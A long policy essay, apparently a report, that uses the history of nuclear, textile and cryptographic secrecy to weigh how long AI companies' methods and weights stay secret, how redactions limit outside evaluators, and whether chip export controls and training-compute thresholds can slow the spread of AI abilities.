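In 1933 Leo Szilard, then a refugee in Britain, thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which particles from one atom break up other atoms, which release more particles. He feared that it could be used to make a bomb, so he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few trusted countries share dangerous results only with one another. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought that the reaction wouldn't work and that scientific secrecy was wrong.

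The discovery of fission made the question of secrecy urgent. Uranium could sustain a chain reaction if each atom that split released enough neutrons, and Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists to hide their findings on this from Germany. When he suggested it to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi replied "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same question, but he only warned that a cable about secrecy might follow. None came for weeks, and in March the French team published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

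Fermi and Szilard's group got the same result about a week after the French. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay printing them. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, to record who had made each discovery first, but the journals would hold them back. Manuscripts would circulate only among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and so did a competing laboratory in Washington.

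Joliot refused. He believed in open science, doubted that every laboratory would comply, and needed to publish first to win money for research on nuclear power. His team had also seen a news report that wrongly credited an American laboratory with their result. On 22 April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases. Physicists in Britain and Germany then warned their governments about uranium, and by the end of the month the German war office had a secret project.

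A second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, worked better because much of Europe was at war. Columbia asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite, a form of carbon, suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper but agreed. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper explaining that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could probably sustain fission. In June Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, began asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything American journals published on fission, without government help.

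The graphite result stayed out of print until August 1945. Weart thinks publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Aschenbrenner cites the same story as proof that secrecy works. But the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle worked out in 1941 that impurities in the graphite had spoiled the measurement, and the army judged pure graphite too expensive.

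Turner's idea was harder to keep secret. In July 1940, about two months after Turner wrote his paper, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested to the German army that a reactor could make a new element for use in a bomb.

The secrecy around the atomic bomb itself helped reveal the project. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that Soviet scientists guessed the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals.

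### Spies in the Manhattan Project

The US government hid its bomb programme from Germany, from its Soviet ally and from most of Congress. Germany seems to have learned little, but the Soviet Union received about 10,000 pages of documents.

The first important leak came from John Cairncross, a British civil servant. In September 1941 he gave the Soviet Union a summary of a secret British report, finished two months earlier, which concluded that a uranium bomb was practical. In March 1943 Soviet intelligence learned that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb, about two years after American chemists first isolated the element.

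The bomb design leaked from Los Alamos. From October 1944, Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, gave Soviet agents information on the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist on the British team, provided a far more detailed account, which Moscow had by October 1945. Having two sources helped convince Soviet officials that the design was genuine, and the Soviet Union copied it for the bomb it tested in August 1949.

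Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's workers were spies, and most spied out of political conviction. Ord cites a common estimate that the spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The historian David Holloway thought that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any stolen information, which would have extended the American monopoly from four years to six or seven. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that spying saved much time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, but he accepts that it greatly reduced their uncertainty.

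Before August 1945, governments held back because nobody could be sure that a bomb would work at a price a country could afford. The bombing of Hiroshima removed that doubt, and Stalin immediately expanded his programme.

Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published much of the science behind the bomb in an official account, the Smyth Report. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted the report to make clear what the project's scientists could discuss after the war and what they could go to prison for revealing. The first printing included a sentence about reactor poisoning, a build-up of by-products that can shut a reactor down. Officials removed it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

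Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes nine young physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, outsiders to the bomb project, who set out in the autumn of 1945 to learn how the bomb worked and publish what they found. The War Department objected. Former Manhattan Project scientists were arguing at the time that there was "no secret to be kept".

### British textile machines

Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home for more than a century. A law of 1718 restricted the emigration of skilled workers, and from 1749 Parliament banned the export of more and more types of textile machinery. By 1786 the bans also covered equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods (Jeremy, 1977, *Damming the Flood*).

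One of the most valuable machines was Richard Arkwright's water frame, a cotton-spinning machine patented in 1769 (World History Encyclopedia's *The Textile Industry in the British Industrial Revolution*). Samuel Slater learned how it worked as an apprentice to a partner of Arkwright's. According to American Heritage, he decided to leave after reading that Pennsylvania had paid £100 to the designer of a textile machine. He then got permission to supervise the building of a new cotton works, where he learned more.

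Slater memorised what he could and sailed in 1789 without any drawings. A Rhode Island merchant, Moses Brown, already owned some imitations of British machines, but nobody could get them to work properly. Slater rebuilt them, and he and Brown opened a water-powered mill in December 1790 (Smithsonian Magazine's *How Industrial Espionage Started America’s Cotton Revolution*). By 1812 at least 300 British mechanics were working in the Philadelphia area alone.

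The American mill came 21 years after Arkwright's patent, but the British bans only partly caused the delay. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* partly attributes the timing of Philadelphia manufacturers' adoption of each machine to market forces and technical difficulties. America was also at war with Britain for eight of those 21 years.

Enforcement was weak. According to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short summary of Jeremy's research, smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against getting caught. Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler, got out of England with his tools and explained how to customs officers in Boston by quoting a satirical poem that excuses false oaths. The officers laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

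British policy also fell behind the technology. Craftsmen at first carried much of the know-how in their heads, but it gradually moved into machine tools and drawings. Parliament let skilled workers leave freely from 1824 and ended the machinery controls in 1843. Jeremy concludes that by then the policy had become contradictory and impossible to enforce.

### Public-key encryption

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages had to share a secret key beforehand. In 1970 James Ellis, an engineer at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. A person could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different key for unlocking them, but Ellis had no practical way to do it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined GCHQ, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening using large prime numbers.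 His colleague Malcolm Williamson found a related method the following year.

GCHQ shared the work only with the NSA, and nobody is known to have leaked it. But in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea, along with a method much like Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks and published it. GCHQ did not reveal its earlier discovery until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

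GCHQ's security was excellent, and it still had Cocks's method to itself for only four years.

### How long did the followers take?

Follower lag is the time between a leader's achievement and a rival's matching it. The four histories give these examples:

| Achievement | Leader | Follower | Lag | How the follower caught up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting neutrons from fission | Paris, March 1939 | New York, March 1939 | About a week | Its own experiment |
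| Idea of making bomb material in a reactor | United States, May 1940 | Germany, July 1940 | About 2 months | Its own research |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years | Spying and its own research |
| Arkwright's spinning machine | Britain, 1769 | United States, 1790 | 21 years | A skilled emigrant |
| Practical public-key encryption | GCHQ, 1973 | MIT, 1977 | 4 years | Its own research |

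Leaks mattered in only two of these cases. The lags also tended to be longer when the follower had to build something. Soviet scientists knew about plutonium in March 1943 but needed more than six years to find enough uranium, build reactors and make a bomb.

The table leaves out secrets that nobody rediscovered for a long time, so it probably makes secrecy look weaker than it is. Obstetric forceps, for example, stayed secret for more than a century. But few people were looking for a better way to deliver babies with instruments, whereas several well-funded laboratories were working on fission in 1939, and many are working on AI today.

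### Four kinds of secret

A government or company may be trying to hide that something is possible, the general idea, the detailed method, or the object itself. These often come out at different times:

| | That it is possible | General idea | Detailed method | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Soviet Union told by spies in 1941; proved to everyone in August 1945 | In journals in 1939 | Passed on by spies from 1943 | Never stolen |
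| Textile machines | Obvious from British cloth on sale abroad | Known to many mill workers and visitors | Carried abroad by skilled workers | Smuggled |
| Public-key encryption | Published in 1976 | Published in 1976 | Published in 1977 | None apart from the method |
| Frontier AI model | Obvious once a company releases or announces it | Largely published | Partly secret | Secret unless the developer releases the weights |

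With the bomb, the general idea of a chain reaction became public first. With textile machines, foreigners could tell from the cloth that the machines existed before they knew how to build them. With encryption, outsiders published the idea and the fact that it was possible at the same time.

Soviet agents obtained a sample of uranium-235 from a spy in Canada, but it weighed 162 micrograms, and a bomb needed kilograms. The detailed method was therefore the most valuable thing they could steal. Encryption requires only the method, which a competent programmer can turn into software.

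AI has features of both. A rival who steals a training method still needs a large amount of compute and some months to use it, while one who steals the weights gets the finished model.

### What AI companies can hide

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, its competitors learned that an AI model could find serious flaws in widely used software. They could then justify spending money on the same goal, much as Stalin could after Hiroshima. A company can avoid this only by keeping the achievement secret, which it can't do if it wants to sell the model or warn people about it.

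An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method that makes training cheaper or models more capable. AI companies published most of their important methods until the early 2020s and then largely stopped. Unpublished methods still spread when researchers change employers, and a talented researcher can rediscover a method after hearing roughly what it achieves.

Keeping a developer's methods secret doesn't prevent distillation, because a rival can train its own model on the outputs of the developer's model without learning those methods. Arkwright could sell cotton thread without giving customers much help in building a spinning machine, but an AI company's product gives competitors potential training data every time they use it.

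Weights are easier to guard than methods in one respect, because a researcher can memorize a method but would have to copy an enormous file to steal a frontier model's weights. Companies can slow such copying by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that store the weights, as Anthropic began to do in 2025. But they cannot lock the file away in one place, because many computers need copies to serve customers. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that protecting weights from foreign governments would require unprecedented security.

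The follower lag in AI is short. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, are still some months behind. The lag may be longer for the most demanding skills, since Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. The lag is also longer than comparisons of public models show, because companies test their strongest models for months before releasing them.

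Even so, a lag of months means the leaders' algorithmic secrets either spread quickly or matter less than the companies think. Followers may also make up for missing methods by distilling the leaders' models. If so, tighter security at the laboratories would not lengthen the lag much.

### Aschenbrenner and Ord on Los Alamos

In his 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner estimated that the algorithmic secrets developed over the following few years could be worth as much to China as having ten or more times the compute. He thought it made little sense for the United States to limit China's access to chips while American companies let these secrets leak.

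Aschenbrenner described the AI labs' security as that of an ordinary start-up. Thousands of people had access to important secrets, with little vetting, and some discussed them at parties in San Francisco. US prosecutors had charged a Google engineer with stealing AI files by pasting them into a notes application, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to his own account. Aschenbrenner predicted that without better security, key breakthroughs towards human-level AI would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

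His remedy resembles Los Alamos. Researchers would pass strict security vetting and work in guarded rooms, and the computers that hold the weights would be disconnected from outside networks. He thinks only a government could provide this, because even a private crash programme would probably not stop a determined Chinese effort to steal the weights. Critics say strict security slows research, and he replies that working at 90% speed is better than handing everything to a rival. He also points to trading firms that keep their methods secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation.

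Los Alamos had wartime security in the desert, but its key ideas still leaked. Ord estimates that an AI project with equally good security would lose its main ideas within roughly two months to two years of each breakthrough. Some people hope to build powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safe just before it becomes dangerous. Ord thinks they may have almost no lead left by then, and that safety research therefore has to happen alongside the rest of the work.

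The two men agree that commercial security is too weak, but they disagree about whether anyone should count on a protected lead. Aschenbrenner wants a lead of a year or two, in part to allow time for safety work. The race models partly support him, since in them a leader who is far ahead can be more cautious.

Ord's figures measure how long ideas took to leak, but a country that obtained an idea still had to build the weapon. The Soviet Union learned about plutonium six years before it had a bomb, so the leak did not immediately end the American lead. An AI company that already has enough chips could use a stolen method in its next training run, so Ord's warning applies more to AI than to the bomb.

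One objection, which he acknowledges, is that only the Soviet Union spied this successfully, and it could recruit from communist groups in British and American universities. China has no comparable following among American AI researchers, but it does have money. Rivals can also legally hire AI companies' staff, a problem Groves did not face. Aschenbrenner heard that one Chinese company had emailed job offers to almost everyone named on a Google research paper.

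The deadline for Aschenbrenner's prediction passed in June 2026. Nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies can say whether it came true, since a successful thief would have no reason to announce the theft.

### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

In the second half of 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models independently discovered mathematical flaws in cryptography that internet services rely on. A software update cannot remove such flaws if it keeps the same algorithms. The companies had to decide how to handle a discovery that was dangerous to publish, and both told the US government.

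On 2 December three US agencies, including the NSA, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A day later, the *Financial Times* linked the warning to Anthropic and OpenAI.

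On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that confirmed the report. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the dates of the discoveries. They also said that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they were adding safeguards to stop models from helping people attack widely used cryptography.

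The companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, instead of "several years out" (Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). The chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, gave some outside confirmation, saying that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

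The companies have therefore kept the method secret while revealing that it exists. They had little choice, because nobody would replace working encryption without a reason. But other researchers now know there is something to find, as Cocks did when a colleague described Ellis's problem to him. The NSA also published a list of encryption methods for its operators to remove, but the government had not approved those methods, so the list may not help outsiders much.

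Two separate discoveries within a short time suggest that a third is likely. If five other organisations each had a 10% chance of finding the weaknesses in the next six months, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. These numbers are invented, but the companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

The similarities between the two companies weaken the evidence. They build similar models from largely the same published research, hire from the same small group of people, and deliberately test their models on cryptography. They also have more compute than almost anyone else. Because they withheld the details, outsiders can't tell whether they found the same weaknesses or how far apart in time the discoveries were. Discoveries two weeks apart would be much stronger evidence against relying on secrecy than discoveries five months apart.

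Someone may also have made the discovery first and kept it secret, as GCHQ did. British officials call the discovery new, but they can speak only for what they and their allies knew.

Withholding the method is still reasonable, because the secret only has to last until people have replaced the weak encryption. Large technology companies may manage that in 2027. Hospitals and factories with old equipment will probably take much longer, and the method may become public before they finish. New encryption also can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later (Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

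### What secrecy costs overseers

Secrecy also hides information from people who are supposed to check on AI companies. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent part of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which gave it extensive internal data.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers".

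If Anthropic has found ways to speed up AI research, publishing them would help every competitor and intensify the race, which is a serious reason to redact them. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell how many were necessary. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently, but they will not be able to see it.

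In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders could not have made that criticism with much confidence without access to the private version.

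General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, worried that Congress would cut off his budget or investigate him after the war, so he put a great deal of effort into hiding the project from politicians. He largely kept it secret from Congress but failed to keep it secret from the Soviet Union. A company can likewise be better at keeping secrets from a legislature than from a foreign intelligence service, because a legislature has to ask for information that a spy can steal.

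METR's arrangement was better than total secrecy. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. A government could go further and require companies to show the unredacted evidence to several evaluators who don't depend on the companies for access. Each extra reader makes a leak slightly more likely, but the spies at Los Alamos worked on the bomb themselves, and a few more vetted evaluators would add little to the risk from the thousands of employees who already have access.

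### Evidence that would settle the question

Part of Szilard's 1939 plan could be adapted to measure how long AI secrets last. Physicists would have sent their unpublished papers to journals, which would have recorded the dates. AI companies could deposit sealed, dated descriptions of their most valuable methods with a trusted body. After two or three years, researchers could open them and check when each method had appeared at other companies, and whether those companies had stolen it, hired someone who knew it or found it themselves.

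If other researchers independently discovered most methods within a few months, Aschenbrenner's guarded rooms would be a poor investment, and governments would do better to prepare for the spread of each new ability. If most methods stayed secret for a year or more and then leaked through theft or careless talk, his case would be much stronger. Cryptography may provide an early test. The companies expect to finish replacing their own encryption by mid-2027, and if a university or a Chinese laboratory publishes the same weaknesses before then, the secret will have lasted less than a year.

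## Is there a physical bottleneck to control?

A rival that obtains an AI company's methods still needs chips to use them. The basic physics of the atomic bomb has been public for decades, but most countries have never had enough enriched uranium or plutonium to build one. Regulators likewise control medicines partly through factories and pharmacies, although anyone can look up what a pill contains. Supporters of compute governance think regulators could similarly control AI through its chips and data centres. Critics such as Horowitz and Kahn doubt that any group of countries can keep chips from a determined rival for long.

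### Chips and uranium compared

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for controlling chips. Unlike data, algorithms and trained models, chips have four properties that help a regulator. Large clusters of chips are easy to detect because they draw so much power. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, and officials can measure how much computing the chips do. At several steps of production, only a few companies can do the work.

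Sastry and colleagues compare how enriched uranium and AI models are produced. Miners dig uranium ore, a mill turns it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and an enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235. In AI, a factory makes chips, and a data centre uses them to train a model. They admit that the match is inexact, because a chip does the processing and so resembles a centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium. On that reading, the model's weights correspond to the enriched uranium, except that weights can be copied.

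| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | 6 to 59 for each type of controlled dual-use equipment | One to three at many steps of production |
| Amount needed | Roughly fixed by physics | Falls as training methods improve |
| Detection | Radiation, and particles on surfaces | No radiation, but large data centres are visible from the air |
| Smuggling | Known seizures are mostly of grams | Thousands of chips at least |
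| Substitutes | Plutonium instead of uranium | Weaker chips in larger numbers, or chips rented abroad |
| Harmless uses | Few for highly enriched uranium | Very many |
| Making a second one | Takes as much material again | Takes a copy of the weights |

AI has the narrower bottleneck at the manufacturing stage. Belfield also makes this point, which is his main reason for borrowing from nuclear institutions. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and factories in Taiwan make nearly all of the most advanced chips. A handful of governments can therefore control most of the supply, whereas the group that coordinates nuclear exports has 48 members.

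Chips are harder to track than uranium once they leave the factory, because they give off no radiation. But large data centres are hard to hide. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI used satellite photographs to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on each roof to estimate how much heat the chips inside could give off. Coloured ghost images of the fans in one photograph showed that they were turning. A group of buildings with few cooling towers probably held no powerful AI chips.

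Cottier and Bye estimate that the site's working chips are equivalent to 81,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip from 2022), with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. A nuclear inspector could not accept a fourfold range for a stock of plutonium. Estimates of national totals are even less certain. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Satellites can show that a large site exists, but an agreement capping the number of chips in each country would need inspectors on the ground.

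AI differs most from the bomb once a model has been trained. Sastry and colleagues cite research showing that knowledge of bomb design is often not enough to build a bomb, whereas published weights let someone with moderate skill skip the expensive training stage. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so chip controls can't stop a small group from using a downloaded model, though they can limit how many people the model serves.

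### How quickly the requirement falls

Enriching uranium has become more efficient too. The first large American plants pushed uranium gas through porous barriers and used roughly 50 times as much electricity as modern centrifuges do for the same work. Centrifuge plants are also easier to hide. But this change took decades, and a bomb still needs about as much enriched uranium as it did before.

The efficiency of AI training is improving much faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests of AI on a single scale to compare models from different years. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a fifty-fold reduction takes a little over two years.

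If a model needs 10²⁶ operations (basic calculations) to train today, a model of equal ability will need 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ after *t* years. The last column below shows how many H100 chips that would take, assuming that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (about 40% of its maximum) and that training lasts 90 days.

| | Operations needed | H100 chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
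| In one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 |

A cluster of 32,000 chips fills a large data centre that a satellite could find, but a cluster of 890 could fit inside an ordinary commercial building.

The sixfold rate is uncertain. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the compute needed falls sixtyfold each year for developers matching an ability that someone else has already reached. A critic replied that the result depended heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the higher figure were right, the requirement after two years would be about 2.8 × 10²² operations, which nine H100s could do in 90 days.

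### What happens to a fixed legal limit

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 sets it at 10²⁶. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends such thresholds as a first filter. A regulator can apply one before there is a model to test, then examine the models above it more closely.

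Suppose legislators set the limit at 10²⁶ operations because a model trained with that much compute can do something dangerous. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model a year later with a sixth of the compute, and the regulation would not apply. After about 15 months, the compute needed would also fall below the European limit.

The same limit also covers more models over time, because developers keep using more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European limit by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or raise the limit over time.

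Some writers want compute thresholds to rise, while others want them to fall. Belfield expected the 10²⁶ threshold to rise so that it would cover only a few frontier systems. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to lower it whenever tests show that a new model has matched an older one with less compute. A rising threshold makes sense for watching whoever is ahead, and a falling one for keeping a particular ability from spreading, so a single threshold can't serve both aims for long. The EU can adjust its threshold quickly because the European Commission can change it without full parliamentary approval.

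The higher limit was already missing important models by December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a limit of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has proposed 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

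Lowering the limit tenfold offsets about 15 months of progress at the sixfold annual rate, so legislators would soon have to lower it again. After two or three such cuts, the rule would cover university laboratories.

A law's effect also depends on which calculations it counts. When the EU drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90% to 99% of the compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that developers now rely much more on later training in reasoning, on data written by other models, and on distillation. Rules often don't count the compute used for these methods.

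One alternative is to measure how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt limits based partly on this score, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would not become outdated just because training got cheaper. But Kaplan points out that the score doesn't measure anything a model learns later, including much of its skill at writing code and solving scientific problems.

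### Export controls and the Chinese shortage

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Some Chinese developers got around the controls by buying smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research centre, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. Other developers rented chips in foreign data centres, which was generally legal.

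*AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information that renting chips became more popular after American officials cracked down on smuggling in late 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot reportedly got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and those data centres were vital to training its Kimi K3 model.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that supplies a significant amount of compute to companies based in China. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt from the second requirement if their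 suppliers report the shipments.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant amount at 12 million units of processing performance. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, low enough to cover the 890-chip cluster in the table above. The rule also adds together the chips in data centres that work as a single system, so a customer can't avoid the limit just by splitting a job between sites. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million plan to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

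China is much shorter of chips than of electricity or buildings. Everlyn and colleagues put its data-centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. But Somala and Bye (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026) expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. They think export controls will hold back Huawei's efforts to catch up. The site in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's chips, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

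Even 7% is a lot of compute. If all the working chips at the Huawei site trained one model at the efficiency assumed earlier, they would complete 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. The site probably serves many customers, and Huawei's chips may be less efficient than assumed. Still, the estimate suggests that the controls do more to limit how many large models Chinese companies can train, and how many people can use them, than to prevent China from training one.

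The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, a risk that Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024. If China no longer needed American technology, it would lose nothing when the United States refused to sell. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was halting sales to China altogether, and the Chinese government has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy domestic ones.

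### How much time can chip controls buy?

The day after Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong that it was bad news for plans that rely on monitoring large clusters. Some of those plans assume that small, unmonitored clusters will stay harmless for years. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered only "most" of Anthropic's models. The strongest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and their successors probably will too.

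Better methods help the leaders as well as the followers. A company that learns to train today's best model with a sixth of the compute can apply the same methods to all its chips and train a better one. The leaders are still buying chips. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. Much of that money goes on serving customers, so it is weaker evidence of the need for compute in training than it first appears. But Kaplan, who has just reported how little compute most of his company's models needed, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

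Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may decide when an ability spreads, and to whom, without deciding whether it spreads. A simple formula gives a rough idea of the delay:

*delay in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log 6*

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a given model after about 15 months. With a fourteenth, roughly the ratio between the Huawei site and Colossus 2, it would take about 18 months. The formula assumes that the follower learns new training methods as soon as the leader does and that neither side copies the other's models.

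The actual delay seems to be much shorter. Researchers at DeepSeek privately estimated in October that the best Chinese models were three to six months behind the best American ones, according to Parekh. Rented chips and distillation probably explain much of why it is shorter. The same researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months if American companies stopped distillation completely.

A delay of nine or even 18 months could help defenders, but it is a poor substitute for the nuclear bottleneck, which has kept most countries from building a bomb for 80 years. Belfield said in 2024 that his proposed institutions would be much less attractive if developers learned to spread training across many sites or if training methods improved significantly, and the second of these has largely happened.

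### Testing the bottleneck

The most useful missing figures are the amounts of compute used to train the first model with a dangerous ability and each later model that matched it. AI companies usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, but could report them to a regulator in confidence. The ability to find serious software flaws as well as the first Mythos did would be a good one to start with. If the compute needed to match it falls sixfold a year, a law based on training compute will need constant revision. If it falls much more slowly for this kind of skill than for ordinary tests, chips are a better bottleneck than the averages suggest.

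A government could also run the experiment itself. At the sixfold rate, a good team with 890 H100s and 90 days should be able to match, by the end of 2028, a model that takes 32,000 H100s today. The team would have to avoid distilling a stronger model, since otherwise the result would show only how well copying works.

The November rule may provide evidence sooner. If chips matter as much as the people who wrote it believe, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027. But Anthropic and OpenAI began to police distillation much more aggressively in September, which could also widen the gap. Researchers could compare companies like Moonshot, which have lost the rented Nvidia chips they depended on, with Chinese companies that already trained on domestic chips. Both groups have lost access to distillation, so the comparison could help isolate the effect of losing chips.

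## Can the danger be measured before harm occurs?

Regulators count chips and the computing operations used in training partly because they cannot directly measure how dangerous an AI model is. In the older cases, officials have better ways to judge danger. Drug regulators assume trials will reveal most serious harm before a medicine goes on sale. Nuclear regulators assume engineers can calculate how often a reactor will fail, even if no plant like it has failed. Arms control negotiators assume everyone has already seen what the weapon does.

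None of these assumptions fits AI well. Tests can now show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are much worse at showing that a model is safe.

### Trials, calculations and demonstrations

A drug trial measures harm by comparing groups of patients. Researchers choose an endpoint, the outcome they will count, such as death within a year. They then assign patients at random to the drug or to a control group, which gets a placebo or the usual treatment. Random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects, so a large difference in deaths almost certainly comes from the drug.

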